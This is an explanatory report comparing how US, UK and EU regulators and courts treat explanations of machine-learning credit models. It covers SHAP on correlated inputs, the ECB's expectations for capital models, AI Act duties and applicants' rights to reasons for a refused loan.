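If the analyst knows only x₂ and ignores its correlation with x₁, x₂ gives no information about x₁, so the expected score stays at its average of 0. If the analyst uses the correlation, an applicant with x₂ = 1 probably has a high x₁ as well. Assuming a linear relationship, the best estimate of x₁ is 0.8, which makes the expected score 1.6.

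SHAP then averages what each input adds when the analyst learns it first and when the analyst learns it second. Breaking the correlation, x₁ adds 2 either way, and x₂ adds nothing:

- x₁ gets ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 2
- x₂ gets ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0

Respecting it, some of the credit moves across:

- x₁ gets ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 1.6) = 1.2
- x₂ gets ½(1.6 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.8

Both answers add up to 2, and neither contains a mistake. The first describes the formula, in which changing x₂ alone would not change the score. An explanation that gave x₂ 0.8 points would therefore lead the applicant to fix something that makes no difference. The second describes how x₂ relates to the score in the population the bank serves, where knowing only x₂ would let someone predict a good deal about who gets a high score.

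The second version can flag an ignored input that stands in for race, like the neighbourhood in the earlier example, but only if the model's list of inputs includes it. Cickovic and Serafino open with the 2019 Apple Card case, in which women appeared to receive lower credit limits than similar men although gender was not an input. Neither version would have shown gender. To check for it with the second version, an analyst would have to add gender to the list with a weight of zero, like x₂.

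Both versions also have practical weaknesses. Breaking the correlation means running the model on unlikely combinations of inputs, such as a very large loan with a tiny monthly repayment. A linear formula still gives a sensible answer for these, but a neural network trained without similar examples may not. Respecting the correlation requires an estimate of how all the inputs vary together. One number was enough for two inputs, but fifty inputs have 1,225 pairwise correlations and more than a thousand trillion subsets, and the relationships may not be linear. Cickovic and Serafino call this version Conditional SHAP and consider it too fragile for routine use, and say it takes too much computation. They say much the same of Causal SHAP, which needs a diagram of cause and effect that most projects do not have.

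### Did the methods fail, or the models?

Cickovic and Serafino scored each method against the weights that generated the data. A serious objection is that an explanation method describes a fitted model, which may not have learned those weights.

Suppose the true outcome is 2·x₁, as above, but training produces the model 0.9·x₁ + 1.1·x₂. Because the inputs are so strongly correlated, this model's scores would still have a correlation of about 0.94 with the correct scores, so its developers might well be satisfied. SHAP, which breaks the correlation between inputs, would credit our applicant's inputs with 0.9 and 1.1. This describes the model faithfully, but the experiment would count it as an error because it ranks x₂ first, and x₂ is irrelevant to the true outcome.

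The PRA's slides contain some evidence for this reading. They list the top ten features from a single run for every combination of method and model. Each of the four methods found eight or nine of the ten true drivers for the linear regression, five or six for the random forest and gradient boosting, and only four for the neural network. The data and methods were the same throughout, so the differences must come from the models.

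In that table, the four methods also chose the same ten features for the neural network, though in different orders. The feature that truly ranked third appeared in all four lists for the linear regression and in none of the other twelve. If the methods were just scrambling the order, their results would be unlikely to be this consistent. It seems more likely that the neural network relied on a different set of features and that the lists reflected this.

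This is only one run of 500, however, and there is another possible explanation. All four methods, in their common forms, test a model on unrealistic combinations of inputs. If the neural network behaves oddly on those combinations, the methods could all be wrong in the same way. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to know which inputs the fitted model uses. For linear regression, the fitted weights show this, but Cickovic and Serafino do not report a comparison with those weights.

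The Bank of England's test shows that a bank can't safely read the true causes of default from a feature attribution chart when the model's inputs are correlated, but it doesn't show how often such charts misdescribe the model itself. The PRA conflated the two when it said that the techniques mislead about "model behaviour". The blog post does the same in places, where it concludes that a chart gives a false understanding of how the model works because the chart highlights features that played no part in generating the outcome.

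How much the distinction matters depends on who is using the explanation. A refused applicant wants to know the reason the model used, even if it predicts default poorly, and a faithful chart would show it. A faithful chart can also alert a validator that a model relies on an irrelevant feature. The risk is that the validator will infer from the chart that the feature causes default, find a plausible reason why, and approve the model.

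An earlier study from another central bank was more favourable to SHAP. In *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions* (2022), a Banco de España working paper, Alonso and Carbó also generated synthetic data, designed to resemble loan applications, so that they could set each feature's importance in advance. They trained hard-to-interpret models, including deep learning models, to predict default, and then compared SHAP with permutation importance. SHAP was better at identifying the features that mattered, although the results varied considerably with the dataset and the model. The two studies do not contradict each other, because SHAP can outperform permutation importance without being reliable. The same objection also applies to the Spanish study, which again judged explanations against the importance of features in the data.

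Cickovic and Serafino propose two solutions. The first is to group related inputs, such as those about credit behaviour, and report the importance of the group. In the two-input calculation this removes the disagreement, because x₁ and x₂ together receive 2 points whichever version the analyst uses. But a group's total can hide an input that stands in for race or sex, and it doesn't show an applicant which fact to change. They admit that with many correlated inputs, even choosing the groups can become a research project.

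The other approach is to ask structured "what if" questions and observe how the output changes. The PRA already expects developers to run this kind of sensitivity analysis under SS1/23, so a validator could already demand it. The choice between the two versions still applies, however. If the validator raises x₂ by 1 and holds x₁ fixed, the score does not change. If x₁ moves with x₂ in the usual way, the score rises by 1.6. The advantage is that the validator has to decide which question to ask and can record the decision, whereas someone reading a SHAP chart may not know that there is a choice.

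### The FCA's examples of good practice

The PRA oversees the safety of banks, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat their customers. The FCA regulates many lenders that SS1/23 does not cover. It has long said it will not write AI-specific rules. Firms liked that position but struggled to see how the existing rules applied to AI.

In early 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The FCA had launched the Mills Review in January to consider AI in retail financial services. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review* (2026) reports that the review followed MPs' criticism of regulators.

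The Mills Review made seven recommendations about how the FCA should adapt. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* explains that the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty will stay as they are. The regime makes named executives answerable for their part of a firm, and the duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The law firm expected the FCA to clarify how both apply to autonomous AI. The FCA will also review which activities fall within its remit.

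The promised guidance, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), came out on 19 October. It is a collection of good and poor practice drawn from the FCA's supervision, industry contacts and AI testing schemes. In June, an FCA official had said that the regulator was discussing governance, model testing, customer outcomes and explainability with firms (FOW, 2026). The analysis on LawFuel identifies three areas of focus in the guidance, none of which is explainability or model testing: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

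This choice of areas fits the FCA's role. Under the Consumer Duty, the natural question about a credit model is whether it treats some customers badly, and a lender can answer much of that by comparing outcomes across groups, without examining the model's internals. A lender can also show that an executive is accountable for a model without the executive understanding it in detail. The FCA's warning about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*) is more relevant to explanation, because a firm that depends on a vendor may also depend on the vendor's account of the model.

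In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone welcomed the publication as a timely reminder that firms need clear accountability and proper controls, particularly where AI informs decisions with serious financial consequences for customers. But David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings shine "little light on regulatory expectations".

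Rundle's complaint has merit when applied to explanation. Examples can show a lender what another firm did well or badly, but the lender still has to judge how far they apply to its own model and customers. An example of a firm using SHAP well to explain its credit decisions would not settle which version of SHAP to use, or whether the chart was faithful to the model. In any case, an applicant who wants reasons for a refusal will look first to UK data protection law.

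The FCA has continued to issue guidance on specific technologies. On 24 November it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The lawyers in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect the FCA to take supervisory and enforcement action over failings it has detected at more than 200 companies. If they are right, lenders may learn from a case against one of them what the FCA accepts as an adequate explanation.

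## European Union: machine learning in bank capital models and the AI Act's duties for credit scoring

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and these banks need its permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. British banks need similar permission, but the PRA has said its model risk expectations are not conditions for getting it. The ECB includes its expectations for machine learning in the document that explains how it decides whether to grant permission.

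A refusal can greatly increase the capital a bank must hold. Suppose a bank has €10 billion of consumer loans. The standard EU formula gives most such loans a risk weight of 75%, so at the basic 8% requirement the bank must hold €600 million of capital against them. If its own model produced an average weight of 40%, the bank would need only €320 million, leaving aside the output floor. In June 2024, banks under direct ECB supervision used internal models to calculate about 60% of their risk-weighted credit exposures, according to an ECB press release (2025).

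The permission comes from the Capital Requirements Regulation, an EU law that binds banks directly. Among other things, it requires a model's risk estimates to be "plausible and intuitive", its inputs to form a reasonable and effective basis for its predictions, and its documentation to let outsiders understand and replicate the ratings. The ECB's guide to internal models (2026) explains how the ECB interprets these requirements. The guide can't add to the law, and banks may depart from anything it labels "best practice" if they comply in another way. The ECB can refuse permission only if it finds that the model breaches the regulation. But poor evidence about how a model works can lead to that finding, so the guide has more force than SR 26-2.

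The ECB added the machine-learning section in July 2025. Its June 2026 update removed material on a different subject, how to estimate the amount borrowers will draw from unused credit lines.

### Which models count as machine learning

The ECB takes what it calls a practitioner's view of machine learning, applying the term to complex statistical techniques that have many parameters, can represent highly non-linear relationships or may need large amounts of data. It says these techniques have "limited explainability/interpretability". The ECB doesn't define either word in this section or distinguish between them, although the PRA gives each its own meaning.

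The ECB's definition of machine learning excludes linear and logistic regressions and clearly includes neural networks. A generalised additive model is harder to place because it can have many parameters and fit complicated curves, yet a reviewer can still interpret it. The ECB lists limited explainability as a feature of machine learning, so a bank could argue that such a model doesn't qualify, which gives the bank a reason to prefer it.

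The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for banks across the EU, makes a similar distinction. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) separate simple linear models, simple non-linear models, and more complex ones such as random forests and neural networks. A bank that switches between these groups would need approval whatever the effect on its capital. The EBA proposes this partly because a more complex model can be harder to interpret and explain, and its assumptions harder to challenge. The draft takes effect only if the European Commission adopts it, but the ECB already expects banks to treat a switch to machine learning as a material change under the existing rules.

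### A network that is slightly better

Suppose the bank already has permission to use a logistic regression with 15 inputs for its consumer loans, and wants to replace it with a neural network with 60 inputs. In pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the regression rates the defaulter as riskier in 78 pairs out of 100, and the network does so in 79.

Even a gain this small can be useful, because a model that separates good borrowers from bad ones more sharply tends to lower the total capital requirement. This is because, under the capital formula, a borrower's risk weight generally rises less than proportionally with the estimated default risk.

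The ECB expects banks to "avoid unnecessarily complex modelling approaches" and to weigh a model's complexity against the improvement in performance. It sets no minimum improvement and lets banks count other benefits, including more efficient decisions and better steering of risk. One extra correct ranking in 100 could therefore justify a more complex model at one bank but not at another.

An ECB inspector would probably first check whether the gain is real. If the bank tested both models on 50,000 borrowers, of whom 1,000 defaulted, the standard error of each accuracy figure would be about 0.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap. Comparing the models on the same borrowers removes much of that noise. The ECB wants validators to pay particular attention to borrowers and periods that the developers did not use for training, because a flexible network can fit chance patterns in its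 training data.

The inspector could also ask whether a simpler model would do. The ECB expects validators to compare the results with those of other possible approaches and to check how much the results depend on the network's settings and on randomness in training. If the bank could raise the regression's score to 78.8 by adding two combinations of inputs, it would have to justify the network by the remaining difference of 0.2.

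Banks commonly sort borrowers into grades with a ranking model and then estimate each grade's default rate from the same past loans. A neural network may separate the borrowers it trained on more cleanly than new ones. Its best grade might show a default rate of 0.3% on the training loans and 0.5% on new loans. The ECB warns that using the same loans for both steps could make default estimates artificially low for apparently safe borrowers and artificially high for risky ones. The bank would have to measure this bias and deal with it.

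### What the explanation must show

The network's 45 extra inputs also add to the bank's work, because the ECB thinks a model with many inputs needs more justification. The bank has to show an economic rationale for the model and its inputs, with help from people who know the lending business.

Suppose the network's estimate of default risk falls as income rises to €60,000, then climbs above that level. There may be a good reason, such as high earners who depend on irregular bonuses, or it may be an accident caused by a few bad loans. When the relationship between inputs and outputs is not straightforward, the ECB expects the bank to use "a set of explainability techniques and tools". These should measure how much each input contributes across all predictions, show how the output changes with each input, and show how much the key inputs contribute to each prediction.

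The ECB asks the bank to know the state of the art in explanation tools, document why it chose its own, and record their weaknesses and limits. It does not name SHAP, LIME or any other method, but it particularly emphasizes tools that are themselves models, a description that fits LIME. The explanations should at least be "robust, accurate and actionable". Validators must examine the tools as well as the credit model at least once a year, and consider whether the tools are adequate and appropriate.

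The ECB explicitly expects validators to check explanations such as SHAP charts before filing them. This is much closer to a test of faithfulness than anything in the American or British texts.

But the ECB doesn't explain how to measure accuracy. It wants each input's contribution "to the model prediction", which most naturally means that an explanation must match the model. The Bank of England's researchers scored explanations against the true causes in their synthetic data, so a bank could not show accuracy in this sense just by repeating their experiment. The ECB also doesn't choose between the two versions of SHAP. A bank could defend either, but it would have to say which question it had asked and how its method handled correlated inputs.

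Robustness may be the harder test for the network. Suppose the bank trains it ten times on the same loans, changing only the random starting point, and gets almost the same accuracy every time. The applicant's use of existing credit is the most important input in six versions, and the time since the last missed payment is the most important in the other four. The explanations might describe every version faithfully, but the bank would struggle to explain to the ECB why its chosen version should rely on one input more than the other. The regression would not have this problem, because training it on the same data normally gives the same weights.

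The ECB wants explanation tools "to support the plausibility and intuitiveness" of a bank's estimates, and a bank eager for permission will prefer tools that make its model look plausible. A faithful explanation might instead show that the network relies on something absurd. The yearly review of the tools is the main protection against choosing them for this reason, provided that the validators are willing to report an unwelcome result.

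### Who has to understand the network

The ECB expects developers, validators, auditors, model users, senior managers, the board and its risk committee to have enough skill in machine learning to do their part in managing model risk. The bank has to work out how detailed an explanation each group needs. A director might need to know in which conditions the model becomes unreliable. A validator needs to be able to reproduce the model, so the documentation should include the random seeds where training relies on simulation and, in some cases, the order of the training data.

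Extensive use of machine learning may also require greater separation between developers and validators. The most robust arrangement puts them in separate units that report to different senior managers. Internal auditors should normally include a detailed review of a highly complex model in their annual plan.

Loan officers can override the model. If the network estimates an applicant's default risk at 9%, mainly because of a fall in income, an officer who knows that the applicant has just returned from parental leave might lower the figure. An explanation is "actionable" in the ECB's sense if it helps the officer make that decision. The ECB expects officers to consult the relevant explanation tools before overriding the model, and it treats an excessive number of overrides as a strong sign that the model's design may be flawed.

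A bank that bought the network from a vendor would face the same questions. The ECB wants the contract to give supervisors full and timely access to the information they require, such as details of the model's development. The bank should also have whatever it needs to validate the model independently. A vendor that refuses to share this information may therefore find it hard to sell its model to banks for use in capital calculations.

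### Permission first, inspection later

Until this autumn, a bank that wanted to make a material change to its credit model had to wait for approval, and the request could trigger a long on-site inspection. Zawya reported that banks sometimes had to run their old and new models side by side for long periods. The ECB (2026) said in a press release of 30 March that it had carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025, more than 90% of them because banks had asked for a first approval or a material change.

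Since 1 October 2026, a bank has been able to start using most material model changes shortly after it submits a complete application. One of its internal control functions must first credibly confirm that the new model complies with the rules. The ECB can inspect the model afterwards. It still assesses a bank's first internal models before use, and it can insist on a prior inspection in "sensitive cases". KPMG points out that the ECB hasn't clearly defined these cases, which leaves its supervisory teams some discretion. KPMG also warns that a later inspection could force a bank to reverse a change.

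The network doesn't fit neatly under either the EBA's draft or the ECB's new process. Suppose it would cut the average risk weight on the consumer loans from 40% to 36%, and the bank's total risk-weighted credit exposures are €40 billion.

| Measure | Result for the network | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in risk-weighted exposures on the consumer loans | 10%, from €4 billion to €3.6 billion | Below the 15% at which a change automatically needs approval |
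| Fall in the bank's total | 1% | Below the equivalent limit of 1.5% |
| Type of model | From simple regression to neural network | Needs approval anyway under the EBA's draft |
| Capital saved if the ECB lifts its floor | €32 million | Available only after an on-site investigation |
| Capital saved at first | €6.4 million | The ECB's floor holds risk weights at 98% of their current level |

If only the size of the saving mattered, the bank would just have to notify its supervisor two months ahead. It needs permission because the network is more complex and harder to interpret. But unless the ECB considers the case sensitive, the bank could start using the network before any ECB inspector has examined its explanations in detail. The bank's own validator may well be the one who decides whether the evidence is good enough for first use.

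The floor makes the capital risk reasonable, because the bank would hold at most €6.4 million less than before while it waited for an inspection. The floor does not protect loan applicants, though, and the network may begin to affect them immediately.

The EBA would also relax the rules on some later changes. A bank would have to give advance notice if it adopted a more lenient test of how well its model ranks borrowers or predicts defaults, or if it reorganised its validators. The EBA doesn't list tests of explanations among these changes, so on a plain reading, a bank could drop one and tell its supervisor afterwards.

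### What the AI Act asks of a credit score

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if a lender intends to use it to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness. This does not apply to loans to companies or to systems that detect financial fraud. Under the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, systems that banks use to calculate capital requirements should not count as high-risk either.

Banking law can still bring the network under the AI Act. The "use test" in the Capital Requirements Regulation requires a bank's internal ratings to play an essential role in its credit approvals and risk management, so the bank can't keep one model for its supervisor and another for its business. The ECB says this test is how the AI Act could affect capital models. A bank that kept the network out of loan decisions to avoid the Act would have to give the ECB adequate reasons.

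The Act divides its duties between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, who uses it. EIMF's *EU AI Act* notes that a bank may be both if it builds the system in-house. The provider must prepare technical documentation before the system goes into service. For the network, this would describe its general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the developers designed it to optimise, and the relevance of its different parameters.

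Article 13 requires the system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This is a limited requirement, because a loan officer could correctly interpret a score of 0.07 as meaning that about seven in 100 similar applicants will default without knowing why this applicant received it. The provider's instructions must cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The ECB's demand for each key input's contribution to each prediction is far more specific.

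Article 14, on human oversight, adds some pressure. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. A loan officer who sees only the number 0.07 would find it hard to know when to reverse it, so a bank has a good practical reason to provide more than Article 13 strictly demands. (The applicant's own right to an explanation is in a separate article.)

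The larger difference is that, for credit scoring, the Act lets providers assess their own compliance, with no outside body involved. If the bank built the network itself, its developers would write instructions for its loan officers, and the bank would then declare that both had complied. National financial supervisors can investigate later, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 13 is more useful when the bank buys a scoring system, because it gives the bank a legal claim to information that the vendor might prefer to withhold.

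### The delay and the missing standards

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in June the European Parliament and the Council adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which simplifies the Act and postpones them. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems, including those that score individuals' creditworthiness, from 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The Act generally does not apply to systems already in service by then unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore have a reason to introduce its network before that date and change it as little as possible afterwards.

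One of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the delay in November 2025 was that the technical standards meant to support these duties were not ready. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, took on the work at the Commission's request. Their draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. A firm that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the Act only after the Commission has published a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal. Without such a standard, a bank has to decide for itself what "sufficiently transparent" means for a neural network, and defend that decision if a supervisor disagrees.

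### How the Act fits with banking law

The EBA spent much of 2025 comparing the Act with banking and payments law, with a focus on credit scoring. A&O Shearman's *EBA factsheet on implications of EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the EBA found no significant contradictions, though banks and supervisors will need to do some work to combine the two. The EBA planned no new guidelines and sent its results to the Commission in a letter (A&O Shearman, *EBA letter on outcome of EBA's EU AI Act mapping exercise*, 2025). The Act already has some targeted exceptions for overlapping duties. For example, a bank can meet most of the Act's quality management requirements through the internal governance rules it already follows.

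The Act has no equivalent exception for transparency or human oversight. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), the EBA's annex also matches banking rules to duties for which the Act provides no exceptions or other shortcuts. This could help the bank reuse its work on the network. The bank could include the charts and tests it prepared for the ECB in the technical documentation that the Act requires, and it could use its override procedure as part of human oversight.

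Reusing evidence does not guarantee compliance, however. Hogan Lovells argues that the absence of contradictions between the two frameworks does not mean that they "integrate seamlessly", or that a bank which satisfies its prudential supervisor automatically satisfies the Act. The law firm also sees continuing uncertainty about when statistical techniques fall within the Act. That uncertainty might affect the bank's old logistic regression, but it would be very hard to argue that a neural network that learns from past loans to predict default falls outside the Act.

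The two laws also protect different people. The ECB asks whether the network estimates losses well enough to keep the bank safe, and a model could do that while treating a small group of applicants badly. The ECB recognises part of this problem, warning that when a bank adapts a capital model for lending, it may add variables that carry discriminatory information, or data from sources such as social media. The bank would then need new explanations for the adapted model, because the evidence the ECB reviewed would describe a different one.

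## Explaining a refused loan under US, EU and UK law

A bank scores loan applicants on three factors. One applicant gets 20 points for income, 15 for credit card use and 10 for credit history, for a total of 45. The pass mark is 60, so the bank's software refuses the loan without human review. Although the model is transparent and only adds three numbers, the applicant would get a different explanation in Ohio, Austria and England.

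### United States: the principal reasons

In Ohio, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, give the bank 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. They also require the bank to give specific principal reasons for a refusal or disclose the applicant's right to ask for them. The bank can't just cite its internal standards or say the score was too low, according to wording quoted by a contributor in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*.

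The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, explains the requirements in its official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The bank must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even one with no obvious link to creditworthiness, such as the age of a car. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had moved too recently.

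To decide which factor was the main reason, the bank has to compare the applicant's points for each factor with a benchmark. The CFPB describes two acceptable benchmarks: the average points of applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark, and the average points of all applicants.

| Factor | This applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
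|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| Card use | 15 | 20 | 5 | 28 | 13 |
| Credit history | 10 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 62 | 17 | 64 | 19 |

The applicant falls furthest short on income when compared with people who narrowly passed, but on card use when compared with all applicants, where income ranks last. This could happen if many of the people near the pass mark were high earners who relied heavily on their cards. The bank may use either method, or any other that gives substantially similar results to one of them. Two banks with the same scorecard could therefore lawfully send identical applicants different notices, one listing income first and the other listing card use first.

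The applicant can't learn from either reason what it would take to get the loan. Raising the income score to 30, which is typical of people who narrowly passed, would bring the total to 55. Raising the card-use score to 28, the overall average, would bring it to 58. The applicant could improve the main factor identified by either method and still fall short of 60.

A bank that uses a neural network faces the same choice of benchmark. For a scorecard that adds up points, the version of SHAP that varies each input separately gives the same shortfalls as the second method if the reference group is all applicants, and the same shortfalls as the first method if the reference group is the people who narrowly passed. With a neural network, the bank also has to decide how to treat correlated inputs, and it has no column of points to check the result against.

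The duty to give reasons also covers decisions made by people. If a loan officer refuses an application after reviewing it because its score was borderline, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. If the bank used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires it to disclose the credit score it relied on and up to four key factors that lowered that score, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries was one of them. Those factors do not count as the bank's own reasons, so the applicant may receive two lists that don't match.

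### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB explained how these rules apply to AI in two circulars to the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves the lender unable to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. A footnote dealt with methods that explain a model after the fact, such as SHAP and LIME. Because these only approximate the model, a lender had to be able to validate their accuracy, and the CFPB warned that this might be impossible for less interpretable models.

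The second circular, issued in 2023, concerned the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample notices. The CFPB told lenders not to tick a box unless it accurately and specifically described the real reason. For example, a lender that refused someone because of particular purchases would have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency's statement that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but the CFPB also decided that it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

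Most of what the circulars required follows from rules still in force. Regulation B and its commentary require lenders to give accurate reasons, with no exception for complicated models. The regulation's appendix, in the version CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026, treats "proper use" of the sample forms as compliance. It also states that ticking the closest reason on the list is not enough if the lender used a different factor.

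The footnote is a more serious loss because it contained an instruction for lenders to check whether an explanation method was accurate, and the April 2026 bank guidance has no such instruction.

The circulars may still have some influence. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in consumer lawsuits. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) notes that state examiners, plaintiffs and courts may already have adopted some of the positions in them. It suggests that lenders document how their policies fit the law itself rather than the withdrawn interpretations.

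### European Union: the procedure "actually applied"

In Austria, the applicant would rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 restricts decisions made about a person without meaningful human involvement, as *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes them. A bank may let software alone refuse a loan only if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the applicant has explicitly consented. Another article lets the applicant ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

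The EU's highest court, the CJEU, interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet that she was not creditworthy. But the score the agency disclosed to her indicated very good credit, and it told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

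In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, found that Dun & Bradstreet had met its obligation, even though it had told CK nothing more. She took the city to court. An expert appointed by that court thought she should receive at least the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to supply a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

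The CJEU, by contrast, held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used and how it had used them, according to the Court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A firm must explain its process even if it is complex, but neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The Court reasoned that the explanation is meant to let people contest an automated decision, which they cannot do if they don't understand it.

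The bank's three-factor scorecard might pass this test, because most applicants could follow it. The weights of a neural network would not.

The Court suggested that a national court could accept a counterfactual, which tells the person how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. The applicant was 15 points short, so scoring 30 points for card use instead of 15 would have been enough. The bank could express this as using 30% of the card limit instead of 80%, which is far more useful than an American notice that gives "card use" as a reason. The bank can also verify the counterfactual for any kind of model by changing the application and rerunning the model.

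But the bank would have several true counterfactuals to choose from. Raising income to 35 points would also be enough, as would raising income to 30 and card use to 20. If the scorecard also gave points for the applicant's neighbourhood, the bank could give a counterfactual about card use to avoid discussing the neighbourhood. The duty to explain which data it used offers some protection, because the bank would still have to mention the neighbourhood.

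### Trade secrets and verification

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could not tell CK more without revealing a trade secret. The CJEU held that a firm making this argument must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule generally denied people access if it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU found that this rule conflicted with the GDPR, because a country cannot decide in advance how the interests will be weighed.

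As a result, a firm that claims secrecy has to show its method to someone who can compare it with the explanation. This check is not automatic when a firm gives a clear, plausible explanation and claims no secrets, though data protection authorities can demand the same information.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK should be able to verify the explanation herself, because it feared that firms could otherwise give false information and make her right useless. The Court of Justice did not require the expert's list of other people's scores or any substitute for it. It held that CK could obtain the credit profile the operator had actually relied on, and that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain why that result differed from the one it had given her. This helps when two results visibly conflict, but an applicant with only one result and a believable explanation would have nothing to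 compare.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act adds another right for people affected by high-risk systems, which include most systems for scoring individuals' creditworthiness. The right applies when a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers the effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

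The right in Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR would come first for a fully automated refusal. Article 86 would be more useful to an applicant if a loan officer had considered the score before refusing the loan. Even then the GDPR might apply, because the Court of Justice held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

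The date Article 86 takes effect is not entirely clear. It may have applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, because it is in a separate chapter from the high-risk duties that the Digital Omnibus postponed. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems are in the postponed chapter. A bank could therefore argue that the applicant has no right under Article 86 until 2 December 2027. It might also argue that a scorecard already in use by then remains exempt until its design changes significantly.

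### United Kingdom: information, challenge and human review

English law used to resemble Austrian law because the UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* reports that this changed on 5 February 2026, when section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's Article 22. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new rules are not retroactive, so a refusal in January 2026 would fall under the old ones. Stricter conditions still apply to special category data, such as information about health and ethnic origin.

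The bank may now use its scorecard to refuse the applicant automatically without first showing that one of the old exceptions applies, but it must provide four safeguards. It must give the applicant information about the decision and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

In draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, says the bank must explain how it reached the particular decision and which aspects of the applicant's case influenced it. A general privacy notice is not enough. In its loan example, the guidance suggests that the applicant might need to know which data the system used, the period they covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified.

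The regulator uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice. The bank "must" understand the rules or factors behind its automated decisions well enough to explain them. It "should" be able to verify the results and use a system that leaves an audit trail of the key decision points. A bank that did not follow the advice on verification would therefore not necessarily break the law, but it would find it harder to show that its explanation was true.

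The ICO wants human reviews to be done by a trained reviewer who has access to all the relevant data and the authority to change the decision. The applicant has to be able to ask for the review, so spot checks by the bank don't count. The bank has one month to respond, or up to three in complex cases. The ICO also advises firms to monitor these reviews, since frequent reversals may indicate a problem with the system.

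For this applicant, a reviewer might notice that the high card balance came from one month of medical bills and approve the loan, without needing to know exactly how the scorecard had weighed card use. A US notice does not entitle the applicant to a review like this.

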